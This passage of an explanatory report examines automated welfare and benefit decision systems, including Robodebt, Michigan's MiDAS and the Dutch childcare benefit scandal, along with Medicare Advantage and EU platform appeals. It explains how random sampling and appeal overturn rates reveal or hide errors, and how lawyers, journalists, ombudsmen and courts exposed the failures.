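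Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Two of the three software incidents it examined were design flaws dating from 2018, and the code had worked as its designers intended. This made Deloitte more confident that the system was technically stable but less confident that its rules were right.

The review did not examine decisions made by people or the systems at Services Australia, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). It therefore could not show whether officials would use their discretion well if the software allowed it.

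Deloitte's quality checks failed on the same job. Its report contained dozens of incorrect citations, including AI-generated references to works that did not exist. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It corrected the citations and said the findings were unaffected. The false references are a good reason to check the report's sources, but the Ombudsman's separate investigation supports its main finding about discretion.

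Deloitte also compared the framework with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. None relied on high levels of automation, and all made more use of staff, according to InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*. Using staff is not enough by itself, since officials in the Dutch childcare benefit cases made the decisions themselves and still took whole years of benefit from families over small faults.

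### The argument over restarting cancellations

On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. Announcing the plan in August, Duggan argued that the department had a responsibility to operate the system within the law Parliament had enacted. He made the restart conditional on successful testing, changes to the software and better guidance for decision-makers. The cancellations that had affected the 964 people stayed on hold.

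Welfare and legal organisations on the department's reference group opposed the restart. In a joint statement published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its phone line for help with unfair penalties. The Australian Council of Social Service, one of the groups, argued that cancellations left people unable to buy food or pay rent and did nothing to help them find work.

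The council also objected that the Digital Protections Framework was not in place. The framework is a set of safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament required in 2022, covering matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy. By late October 2026 DEWR had consulted the public on a draft and was still considering the responses.

Some of these objections are to the penalties themselves, so better software would not resolve them. Keeping the other cancellations on hold does respond to the Ombudsman's main criticism of the decisions' lawfulness. But DEWR restarted a far more common kind of cancellation. The groups say there were more than 80,000 of these in one year before the pause. If 1% were wrong, that would be 800 wrongful cancellations a year, nearly twice the annual rate of those that caused the scandal.

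In August 2025 the department's previous head promised not to resume cancellations until it could be "clearly demonstrated" that the process complied with the law, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Groups on the department's reference group remain unconvinced, though its tests may have been thorough. The department could provide better evidence by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of the new cancellations and publish the results.

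### What random checks can find

Suppose a reviewer picks decisions at random and works out each one again from the evidence. If *p* is the share of all decisions that are wrong and *n* is the number checked, then:

chance of finding no errors = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20% of decisions are wrong, 20 random files will all look fine only about 1% of the time. If 5% are wrong, 50 files will show no error about 8% of the time. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

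| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. At two hours per file, one person could check 299 of the 80,000 yearly cancellations in about four months.

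Michigan would have needed to check far fewer files. With 93% of findings wrong, as in the agency's first review, a random sample of two files would have contained no errors only about once in 200 tries. Even among the cases that investigators had handled, a random sample of ten would have contained no errors only 0.3% of the time. A few phone calls to employers and claimants could have shown the agency, in MiDAS's first weeks, that something was badly wrong.

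The phone calls are essential because a reviewer who only ran the same answers through the logic tree again would have approved every finding. Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only half, a 20% error rate looks like 10%, and the chance of finding no errors in 20 files rises from about 1% to 12%.

A small sample is better at revealing a problem than at measuring it. If 4 out of 20 files are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. That result justifies pausing the decisions and checking more files, but the range is too wide for a useful estimate of how many people the agency has harmed.

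Rare types of decision need their own sample. In the last quarter of 2024, about 195,000 people in the Targeted Compliance Framework had their payments suspended. There had been about 110 unlawful cancellations a quarter. At those rates, a random sample of 300 drawn from suspensions and cancellations together would contain no cancellations about 84% of the time, so reviewers could approve every file without seeing a case of the system's harshest penalty. It would be better to sample cancellations separately, or to check all of them, since 36 a month is manageable.

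Even checking every cancellation would have found no errors if the reviewers had used DEWR's procedures as their standard, because all 985 decisions followed those procedures. To find an outdated rule, someone has to compare the rule itself with the current law.

The Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies recommends testing automated systems against the legislation regularly throughout their life and whenever an agency modifies them. The problem in April 2022 was that nobody modified the system. An agency therefore also needs to repeat the test whenever the law changes, even if its policy staff are sure the software can stay the same.

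## What appeals reveal about errors, and what they miss

An agency that never samples its own decisions still learns of some errors when people appeal. But decisions that nobody contests can also be wrong. Michigan's agency had to reverse most of the uncontested fraud findings it rechecked.

### How many Robodebts reached the tribunal

Australians who disputed a welfare debt could eventually take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was free and independent of the department. Carney estimates that about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal.

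Counting the cases was laborious because nobody had labelled them. Staff searched the tribunal's debt files by hand for the royal commission, looking for people whose earnings were recorded as the same every fortnight. Few recipients earn such steady wages, so identical figures suggested that the agency had averaged their pay. Carney compared the number of cases with the 794,000 debts in the scheme. A rate of one in 2,000 implies about 400 cases.

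Other figures give a somewhat higher rate. The royal commission counted 431 rulings in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 that accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. That makes 545 rulings, or one for every 1,460 debts. For the 470,000 debts that the government later identified as based on averaging, the rate is about one in 860, which still means that more than 99.8% of them never had an external review.

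Nobody knows how many people asked the department for an internal review and then gave up, because finding those cases would have taken too much work.

### Why so few people went that far

The tribunal was free, but reaching it took time and persistence. First, the official who had made the decision had to reconsider it, a step the department insisted on although no law required it. Then an authorised review officer had to review it, as the law required. The department allowed 49 days for a review, and some took much longer. In about 2022 it replaced the first step with an explanation from a subject expert, but Carney thinks people may still believe they have to go through it.

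People also needed a formal decision before they could appeal. According to Carney, the department deliberately refused to make one or delayed it, so some people could only keep arguing with the department or give up.

Fear and confusion stopped others earlier in the process. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that some people borrowed money or drew on their retirement savings because they felt pressured to pay. Private debt collectors had an incentive to mention everything the government could do to people who didn't pay. The average debt was about A$2,200, which is a lot for someone on benefits, but a person could reasonably decide that contesting it wasn't worth months of searching for old payslips with no certainty of winning.

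Researchers call the time, paperwork and stress of dealing with an agency "administrative burden", and it tends to be heaviest for people with little money or experience of bureaucracy. So the people who appealed were probably not typical of those with false debts. Someone who trusted the letter and paid a false debt looks the same in the department's records as someone who owed the money.

### The rulings the department did not appeal

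On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. Carney, the law professor who later made the one-in-2,000 estimate, ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

Almost nobody outside the cases could read these rulings. The tribunal heard welfare appeals in two tiers, and first-tier hearings were private, with only the applicant attending. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions "for privacy and historical reasons", according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by the judge Emilios Kyrou. The department had to obey each ruling in the applicant's case, but the next person with the same problem could not look it up.

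The department could have asked the second tier to overrule Carney. That hearing and its result would have been public. Carney counts about 210 first-tier rulings that the scheme was unlawful, none of which the department appealed. His count is lower than the royal commission's 431, presumably because some members doubted the figures without deciding whether averaging was lawful. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the royal commission, put the number at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

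Carney argues that the department avoided the second tier on purpose, because it would have had to apply a defeat there to every debt. Losing at the first tier was cheap. If all 431 people had owed the average amount and ended up paying nothing, the department would have lost less than A$1 million:

431 × A$2,200 = about A$950,000

The scheme's demands totalled about A$1.75 billion. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings and continued averaging, The Canberra Times reported. The commission also found that the lack of appeals had protected the government from bad publicity.

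The 114 rulings that accepted averaging gave the department a partial defence, because an agency that receives conflicting rulings has some reason to treat each one as limited to its own facts. But conflicting rulings are also a good reason to seek a decision from a higher tier. The royal commission found that the 114 rulings did not address the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

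It is also unclear how closely officials read the rulings against them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that these debts were unenforceable. Her reviewers were supposed to catch mistakes before a case reached the tribunal, but they could hardly correct a legal error if she did not know what the tribunal had said about it.

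Carney lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017, after almost 40 years. The royal commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. The department kept averaging until a test case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

### Why the overturn rate does not give the error rate

The tribunal rejected averaging in 431 of 545 rulings, or 79%. The share of averaged debts without a proper legal basis was probably close to 100%, because the law did not allow the department to rely on averaged tax data alone. In other systems, the overturn rate can be far higher than the error rate.

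Let *e* be the error rate, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *r* the share of right decisions that people appeal. If the reviewer is always correct, then:

overturn rate = *ew* ÷ (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

The top of the fraction counts appeals against wrong decisions, and the bottom counts all appeals. Two systems that each make 100,000 decisions can have the same overturn rate and very different error rates:

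| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 20% | 50% |
| Share of wrong decisions that people appeal (*w*) | 1% | 1% |
| Share of right decisions that people appeal (*r*) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Successful appeals | 200 | 500 |
| Failed appeals | 160 | 400 |
| Overturn rate | 56% | 56% |
| Wrong decisions still in force | 19,800 | 49,500 |

The overturn rate equals the error rate only if people are as likely to appeal a right decision as a wrong one (*w* = *r*). Usually people with a good case are more likely to appeal, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate.

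Knowing the number of appeals does not solve the problem. In System A, 200 of the 100,000 decisions end in a successful appeal, which is 0.2%. This percentage is *e* multiplied by *w*, so:

*e* = 0.2% ÷ *w*

The agency can tell from its records that 0.2% of its decisions were overturned on appeal, but not what share of its wrong decisions people appealed. If they appealed 10% of them, the error rate is 2%. If they appealed 1%, it is 20%, and if they appealed 0.4%, it is 50%.

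Real reviewers also make mistakes or have aims other than correcting errors. Tribunal members accepted income averaging 114 times, which lowered the overturn rate. eBay's policy of forgiving every first strike, whether or not it was wrong, raised its overturn rate.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurers publish enough data to try this calculation on a large scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Nearly all their members need prior authorization for some services, which means the insurer must approve the care before it will pay.

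The most complete figures are for 2024 and come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation:

| Stage | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed | 11.5% of denials | About 470,000 |
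| Overturned in full or in part | 80.7% of appeals | About 380,000 |

Patients and their doctors left about 3.6 million denials uncontested. If the reviewers were right every time, 9% of all denials were wrong and 2% were correct. Nothing is known about the other 89%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

To get a narrower range, one has to assume how much more often people appealed wrong denials than right ones:

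| People appealed wrong denials | Implied error rate | Wrong denials still in force |
|---|---|---|
| As often as right ones | 81% | 2.9 million |
| 5 times as often | 46% | 1.5 million |
| 10 times as often | 29% | 830,000 |
| 20 times as often | 17% | 330,000 |

The scenario in the first row is unlikely, because doctors often help with appeals and can presumably tell which ones have a chance. But there is some evidence that many winnable cases go uncontested. Between 2019 and 2024, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If nearly everyone with a strong case had already been appealing in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the overturn rate. The evidence is not conclusive, because insurers also changed which services needed approval during those years.

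What counts as an error is also not always clear. KFF points out that a doctor may have left out a document at first and supplied it on appeal. In that case, the insurer's first decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, although the patient may have waited longer for care.

Ranking two types of decision by overturn rate can even put them in the wrong order. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of ambulance denials in 2022 and won 26% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 64% of the appeals. Although equipment had the higher overturn rate, successful appeals came to about 5% of all ambulance denials and only 1% of equipment denials, so reviewers found proportionately more errors in the ambulance cases. One can't say which type had the higher error rate without knowing more about the denials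 that weren't appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 81% to 67% does not show that first decisions improved, because the new analysis covers only six insurers, leaves out urgent appeals and weights each insurer by its membership.

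The 2025 figures are also harder to use. A federal rule required insurers to publish these percentages on their websites but did not require them to publish the number of requests and appeals. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

In the same analysis, overturn rates were lower in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes (47%), and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may partly reflect more careful review of appeals rather than worse first decisions. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two types of plan. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

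The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Centene overturned more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of their denials in 2024. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, which may affect what doctors request and whether they challenge a denial.

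### Disputes with social media platforms

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. They can appeal to the platform or go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). About 115 million internal appeals were unsuccessful, while the outside bodies that have published reports received only tens of thousands of eligible disputes.

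Many users win their cases at these bodies because the platform does not reply. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among others, asks the platform for the disputed post. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. These decisions have a large effect on the overturn rate:

| Dispute body and period | Against the platform, all decisions | Against the platform, after review |
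|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, November 2024 to August 2025 | 77% | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% | 59% |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84% | 72% |

The first row comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covered 1,565 decisions. The second is based on the Centre's 2026 report, in which 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions were defaults. The figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, come from an article partly written by its staff (Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*).

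The totals can be misleading, as account suspensions show. In its first report, the Appeals Centre said it had decided more than 90% of these cases against the platform, many by default. By March 2026 it had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned only 35% of those suspensions.

Robodebt penalised recipients who didn't reply, whereas the Appeals Centre rules against the platform if it doesn't reply. This is fairer, since the platform has the evidence, but a platform that can ignore the decision has little reason to reply. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes. Users who had won by default wrote to the Appeals Centre every week to express their frustration.

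Whether users benefit from winning depends heavily on the platform. Eder and colleagues report that complainants at User Rights got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms.

Even the 59% overturn rate for cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed depends on who complains. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases and won 68% of theirs. Without them the rate would be about 54%. If such groups choose stronger cases next year, the rate will go up even if platforms make no more mistakes than before. Platforms also pay the Appeals Centre a fee for each dispute it decides, so it has a financial interest in attracting complaints.

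The three organisations filed so many disputes partly to document patterns, such as Slovak hate speech that automated filters had missed. The Appeals Centre passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. It knew of only a handful of these cases in which the platform had followed its recommendation.

### Using one appeal to correct many decisions

If software applies the same faulty rule to everyone, a single ruling can show that thousands of other decisions are wrong. Those decisions will be corrected only if someone with the power to change the rule reads the ruling and acts on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal publish first-tier welfare decisions with significant legal conclusions.

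In October 2024 Australia replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Its president must inform ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body, of any systemic issues that come up in the tribunal's cases. After a referral, the department or agency has three months to report to the council on what it has done. The tribunal can also send important cases to a panel of senior members, and other members must take the panel's rulings into account.

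That December the president made the first referral, about income apportionment, the separate method of dividing pay between fortnights. A panel of the old tribunal had found that the agency had apparently put a recipient's earnings in the wrong fortnights. The department had by then stopped recovering the affected debts, and Carney thinks both it and the tribunal acted reasonably quickly. In March 2025 the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

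Carney still doubts that the new duty would stop another Robodebt. An agency that misses the deadline or leaves the fault uncorrected faces only embarrassment. The three-month deadline is also long for an automated system. In late 2016 the agency was sending 20,000 letters a week, and at that pace it would have sent another 260,000 before its report was due.

He also expects resistance from officials. Welfare departments have long treated tribunal rulings as inconsistent and limited to the facts of each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, a guide for agencies, notes that the royal commission highlighted systemic failures in how agencies dealt with the tribunal.

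Outsiders may not be able to fill the gap, because second-tier welfare hearings are no longer public and the tribunal chooses which decisions to publish. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, compared with 4,358 cases finalised by the end of June. Publishing a small share could be enough if the tribunal picks the rulings that raise new legal questions.

Carney's most serious doubt is that too few cases reach the tribunal. This matters less for a fault as large as Robodebt's, since even one appeal in 2,000 produced hundreds of rulings. It matters much more for smaller faults, such as the one behind the Targeted Compliance Framework's 985 unlawful cancellations. If people had appealed those as rarely as Robodebts, the chance that none of them reached the tribunal would have been:

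(1 − 1/2,000)⁹⁸⁵ = about 61%

As Carney notes, the tribunal did not detect or refer that fault. People may be quicker to challenge a cancelled payment than an old debt, so the true chance could have been lower. But a tribunal member would also have had to notice that the law had changed.

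## How lawyers, journalists and courts exposed the failures

Officials in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands kept applying the same rules after losing individual appeals. They stopped only after people outside the agencies linked the cases. Some staff in Australia and Michigan had noticed the problem before then.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice begins | July 2015 | October 2013 | Full recovery from the mid-2000s, mass stops by 2014 |
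| First known internal warning | 2014, before launch | 2014 | March 2017 |
| Wide publicity | December 2016 | Spring 2015 | 2018 |
| First official inquiry | Ombudsman, January 2017 | Federal and state reviews, 2015 | Ombudsman, report in August 2017 |
| First adverse court ruling | November 2019 | March 2016, preliminary | March 2017, on stopped payments |
| Practice ends | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
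| Delay from warning to end | About 5 years | About 1 year | 2 years 7 months |

Michigan's agency ended its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, which makes its response look the quickest, but until 2017 it kept collecting money from people it had already accused. The Dutch delay looks short because the warning came after parents had been objecting for about three years.

### Robodebt: warnings that did not reach the decision-makers

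The 2014 legal advice against averaging did not reach the cabinet committee that approved the scheme. In January 2015, officials at the Department of Social Services repeated that the plan needed new legislation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief.

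The version that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February still mentioned the need for legislation. The proposal that went to the committee in March did not mention averaging, and it stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The royal commission later recommended that departments attach to such proposals any legal advice on the need for new legislation.

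Staff who handled the cases also raised concerns without success. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt. A year later she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The commission found that Campbell had not engaged with Taylor's concerns.

Public complaints spread in December 2016. Volunteers began collecting people's stories under the name #NotMyDebt, so people who had blamed themselves for losing a payslip could read many similar accounts. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, wrote in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) that calls to the service rose by 300% as the letters went out.

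Much of the early argument was about the roughly 20% of letters sent between July and December 2016 that had not led to a debt. Critics called this the error rate. The department objected, with some reason, because it had sent the letters only to ask about a discrepancy. The more serious errors were among the other 80%, where averaging had produced debts that people did not owe.

The government also attacked its critics. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage complaints, which the royal commission called an abuse of power. The department had never obtained legal advice on averaging. An acting head asked for it in January 2017, but the commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she feared the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

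### Why the 2017 Ombudsman report did not settle legality

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could demand files that a reporter or claimant would struggle to get. Glenn's investigation began that January and covered whether the scheme was lawful. Officials from the Department of Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had worked on that advice for a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort.

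In February the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, and the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 advice. But the Department of Human Services had separately handed over the brief that Morrison signed, which mentioned new legislation, and the Ombudsman's staff asked what that meant. On 1 March the Department of Social Services sent both legal opinions and falsely said that the plan had changed since 2014 to meet the lawyers' concerns.

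Glenn's office therefore had the crucial advice more than a month before it published its report in April. It had also drafted a passage on legality but left it out. The royal commission found that Glenn took none of the steps available to get the legal question resolved, and that he could have published the draft passage anyway, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

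The published report concentrated on the letters, the website and the help available to recipients. On legality, Glenn relied heavily on a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of the Department of Social Services, who wrote that the scheme complied with the legislation. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked.

Both departments then used the report to defend the scheme. Michael Keenan, who became human services minister in December 2017, received a briefing that misdescribed the report's findings. The royal commission concluded that the investigation had done "more harm than good".

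People still misread the Ombudsman's report. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Yet the Commission also wrote that the Ombudsman had "determined" that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, although that assurance came from Pratt's department.

The Ombudsman's office had another chance to address legality in early 2019, when it drafted a section on it for a follow-up report. Renée Leon, by then head of the Department of Human Services, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that publishing the section might influence a court case. The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers sent Leon draft advice that the claimant in that case had good prospects, but she did not correct what she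 had told him.

The royal commission recommended legally requiring agencies to help the Ombudsman's investigations and giving the Ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These changes should make it harder to hide a document, but they would not have solved the other problem in 2017, when the Ombudsman's office had the document and did not publish its doubts.

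### Masterton and Amato

A court can rule on what the law requires only when it has a dispute to decide. In June 2018, Madeleine Masterton, who had worked part time while studying, received a demand for A$3,725 plus the 10% penalty. Victoria Legal Aid took her case to the Federal Court in February 2019. Within a week, the agency had cut the debt to A$603.

The agency then asked for time to recalculate the debt again. It dropped averaging, accepted the income she had originally reported and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that the court therefore had nothing left to decide. Meanwhile, the agency continued to use averaging on everyone else.

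Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case in June for Deanna Amato. The agency had demanded about A$3,000 for six fortnights in which averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold. It had sent eight letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), and she learned of the debt only when the government took her A$1,710 tax refund.

After Amato sued, the agency used its legal powers to get her pay records and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. It waived that amount and returned her refund. A later freedom of information request showed that it had actually underpaid her by just over A$480.

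The government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. But Amato could still claim A$92 in interest on the refund it had taken, which probably made her case harder to close than Masterton's.

On 25 November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful. Two days later, in orders agreed to by both sides, Justice Davies declared the demand invalid because the agency had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, and Amato's own reports showed that she hadn't. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the orders, which described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational" in the legal sense.

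The orders formally concerned only Amato's debt, and the judge made them without a contested hearing. But the reasoning applied to any debt based solely on averaged tax data.

### Did the courts end Robodebt?

The government abandoned averaging before the court made the Amato orders. Stuart Robert, then the responsible minister, recorded that he had told Leon on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. The change became public on 19 November, eight days before the orders.

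The immediate cause was an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, that averaging did not comply with the law. The government asked for the opinion because of Masterton's case. In March 2019 its lawyers had recommended seeking one, but Leon's department took five months to prepare the request. The opinion arrived on 24 September, and Robert heard of it five weeks later.

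The same legal argument had achieved little without a lawsuit. In July 2017 Peter Hanks, the barrister who later represented Amato, criticised the scheme at a conference. During his talk, a government lawyer emailed summaries of it to the department's chief counsel, who passed one to Campbell. Campbell did nothing about it.

In April 2018 Carney published an article arguing against averaging. It strengthened the doubts of an official at the Department of Social Services, which then obtained a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz. The draft was unfavourable to the scheme. The department paid for it but never had it finalised, and debts based on averaging continued for another 15 months.

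Publicity had changed only how the scheme operated. In early 2017 Tudge improved the process and added a manual step before averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated.

The lawsuits were probably necessary, since officials had ignored a speech, an article and a legal opinion, but they might not have been enough without the publicity. Victoria Legal Aid decided to look for a test case after hearing the same complaint from many clients, and it credits campaigners, community groups and academics with part of the result. In the weeks before Amato's hearing, a Senate inquiry was taking evidence around the country and another law firm was preparing a class action, so the government could no longer avoid the problem by cancelling one person's debt.

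### Michigan: a clinic, a union and the auditor

A sharp rise in fraud cases in the Michigan agency's own statistics was a warning sign. The agency recorded an average of about 6,800 cases a year from 2009 to 2013, according to a University of Michigan analysis published by Bridge Magazine. In 2014, the first full year of MiDAS, it recorded 23,385, or 3.4 times that average, and the number rose again the next year. FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015) reported a 2014 total of 27,000 from Luke Schaefer, a social work professor who went through public data after seeing news reports.

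Part of the increase arose because MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so even an accurate system would have found a backlog of cases in its first year. But if the fraud findings had been genuine, judges should have upheld most of them on appeal. They upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, compared with 21% of other appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

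The other 92% included cases that judges had dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so it isn't the share of people they found innocent. Even so, an agency that triples its accusations and then loses most of the appeals has good reason to check some of the files. Waiting for the appeals to finish was a poor substitute, because judges had a backlog of more than 26,000 cases of all kinds by April 2015.

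In 2014, some agency staff told Steve Gray, who ran an unemployment law clinic at the University of Michigan, that the computer was making bad decisions and that nobody inside the agency would listen. Gray and a fellow professor wrote to the US Department of Labor in May 2015. Their letter set off the federal and state reviews, according to Bridge Michigan's *Reformer hired to fix Michigan's unemployment system quits as problems mount* (2020).

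The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, had sued in federal court that April with the United Auto Workers union and several claimants. According to Michigan Public (2015), the center's lead lawyer, Tony Paris, said the agency's findings did not even explain where the supposed discrepancy came from. Lawyers could see that many clients had received the same unexplained accusation, but not the software's rules or how many other people had been accused.

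The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic findings four months after the lawsuit began, before any court had ruled. In March 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected part of the state's request to dismiss the case (*Zynda v. Arwood*, 2016). The parties settled in February 2017. The agency agreed to give people proper notice and time to respond, although it stressed in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) that it had made many of these changes since 2015.

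In a separate lawsuit, Michigan tried much the same defence as Australia. The agency argued that the lead claimant, Grant Bauserman, had no case because it had refunded him, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016). Daniel Di Gregorio, another client of Bauserman's lawyer, had defeated a $33,000 demand before a judge, but weeks later he received a new one for $6,000. Refunds are harder to use as a defence against a union or a class of claimants, because refunding one person leaves everyone else's claim in place.

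The state auditor, who could examine the agency's records as a whole, reported in February and April 2016 that the agency kept sending notices to addresses from which mail had already been returned, and that the notices left out details people needed to defend themselves. The agency accepted the findings. The audits came too late to stop the automatic decisions, but they gave Bauserman's lawyer official evidence for what her clients had been saying.

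Correcting the old cases took longer. The governor's office argued that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor had told his side that the state could review older cases where the agency had broken federal rules (Michigan Public, 2016). Under the state's interpretation, the agency could have kept a false finding in force because the person had learned of it too late.

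### The Netherlands: a lawyer, a memo and two reporters

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefit of about 300 families connected with a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The lawyer Eva González Pérez saw the pattern because many of her clients had used the agency, which her husband ran. Her marriage gave her an unusually good view of the cases, but it may also have made her easier to dismiss.

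She fought the cases for years and complained to the National Ombudsman. In his August 2017 report on 232 of the families, *No Power Play but Fair Play*, he criticised the authority's harsh treatment of them. Unlike Glenn, he identified the central unfairness. But he could only make recommendations, and his report covered one group of parents, although the same practices had affected tens of thousands.

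Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the tax authority's benefits department, had gone further in an internal memo that March, just after the Council of State ruled against the authority over the payments it had stopped. She wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards the parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the public did not learn of the memo until 2020.

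From 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL published a long series of reports based partly on internal documents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed for more information through parliamentary questions, which ministers had to answer. Even so, some parents who received their files in late 2019 found many pages blacked out.

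Political pressure helped keep the harsh practices going. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had collected Dutch benefits led members of parliament to demand tougher checks. Years of court rulings also did much to protect these practices. Until October 2019, the Council of State accepted that a small fault could cost parents a whole year's benefit, so even a parent with an excellent lawyer could lose. In Australia, by contrast, litigation helped to end an unlawful practice.

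A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in November 2020. *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report published the next month, criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The inquiry showed who had known what, but it began after the Council of State had changed its position.

Similar failures occurred outside the Netherlands. The legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, whose work Carney cites, attributes weak control over automated welfare systems partly to complicated appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and political support for strict conditions. Members of parliament who had demanded tougher checks had little reason to look for people those checks had harmed.

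### What each outsider could see

| Outsider | Could see | Lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or legal clinic | The same fault in many clients' cases | Internal advice, and people who never sought help |
| Reporter | Leaked documents and personal accounts | Power to demand files or an answer |
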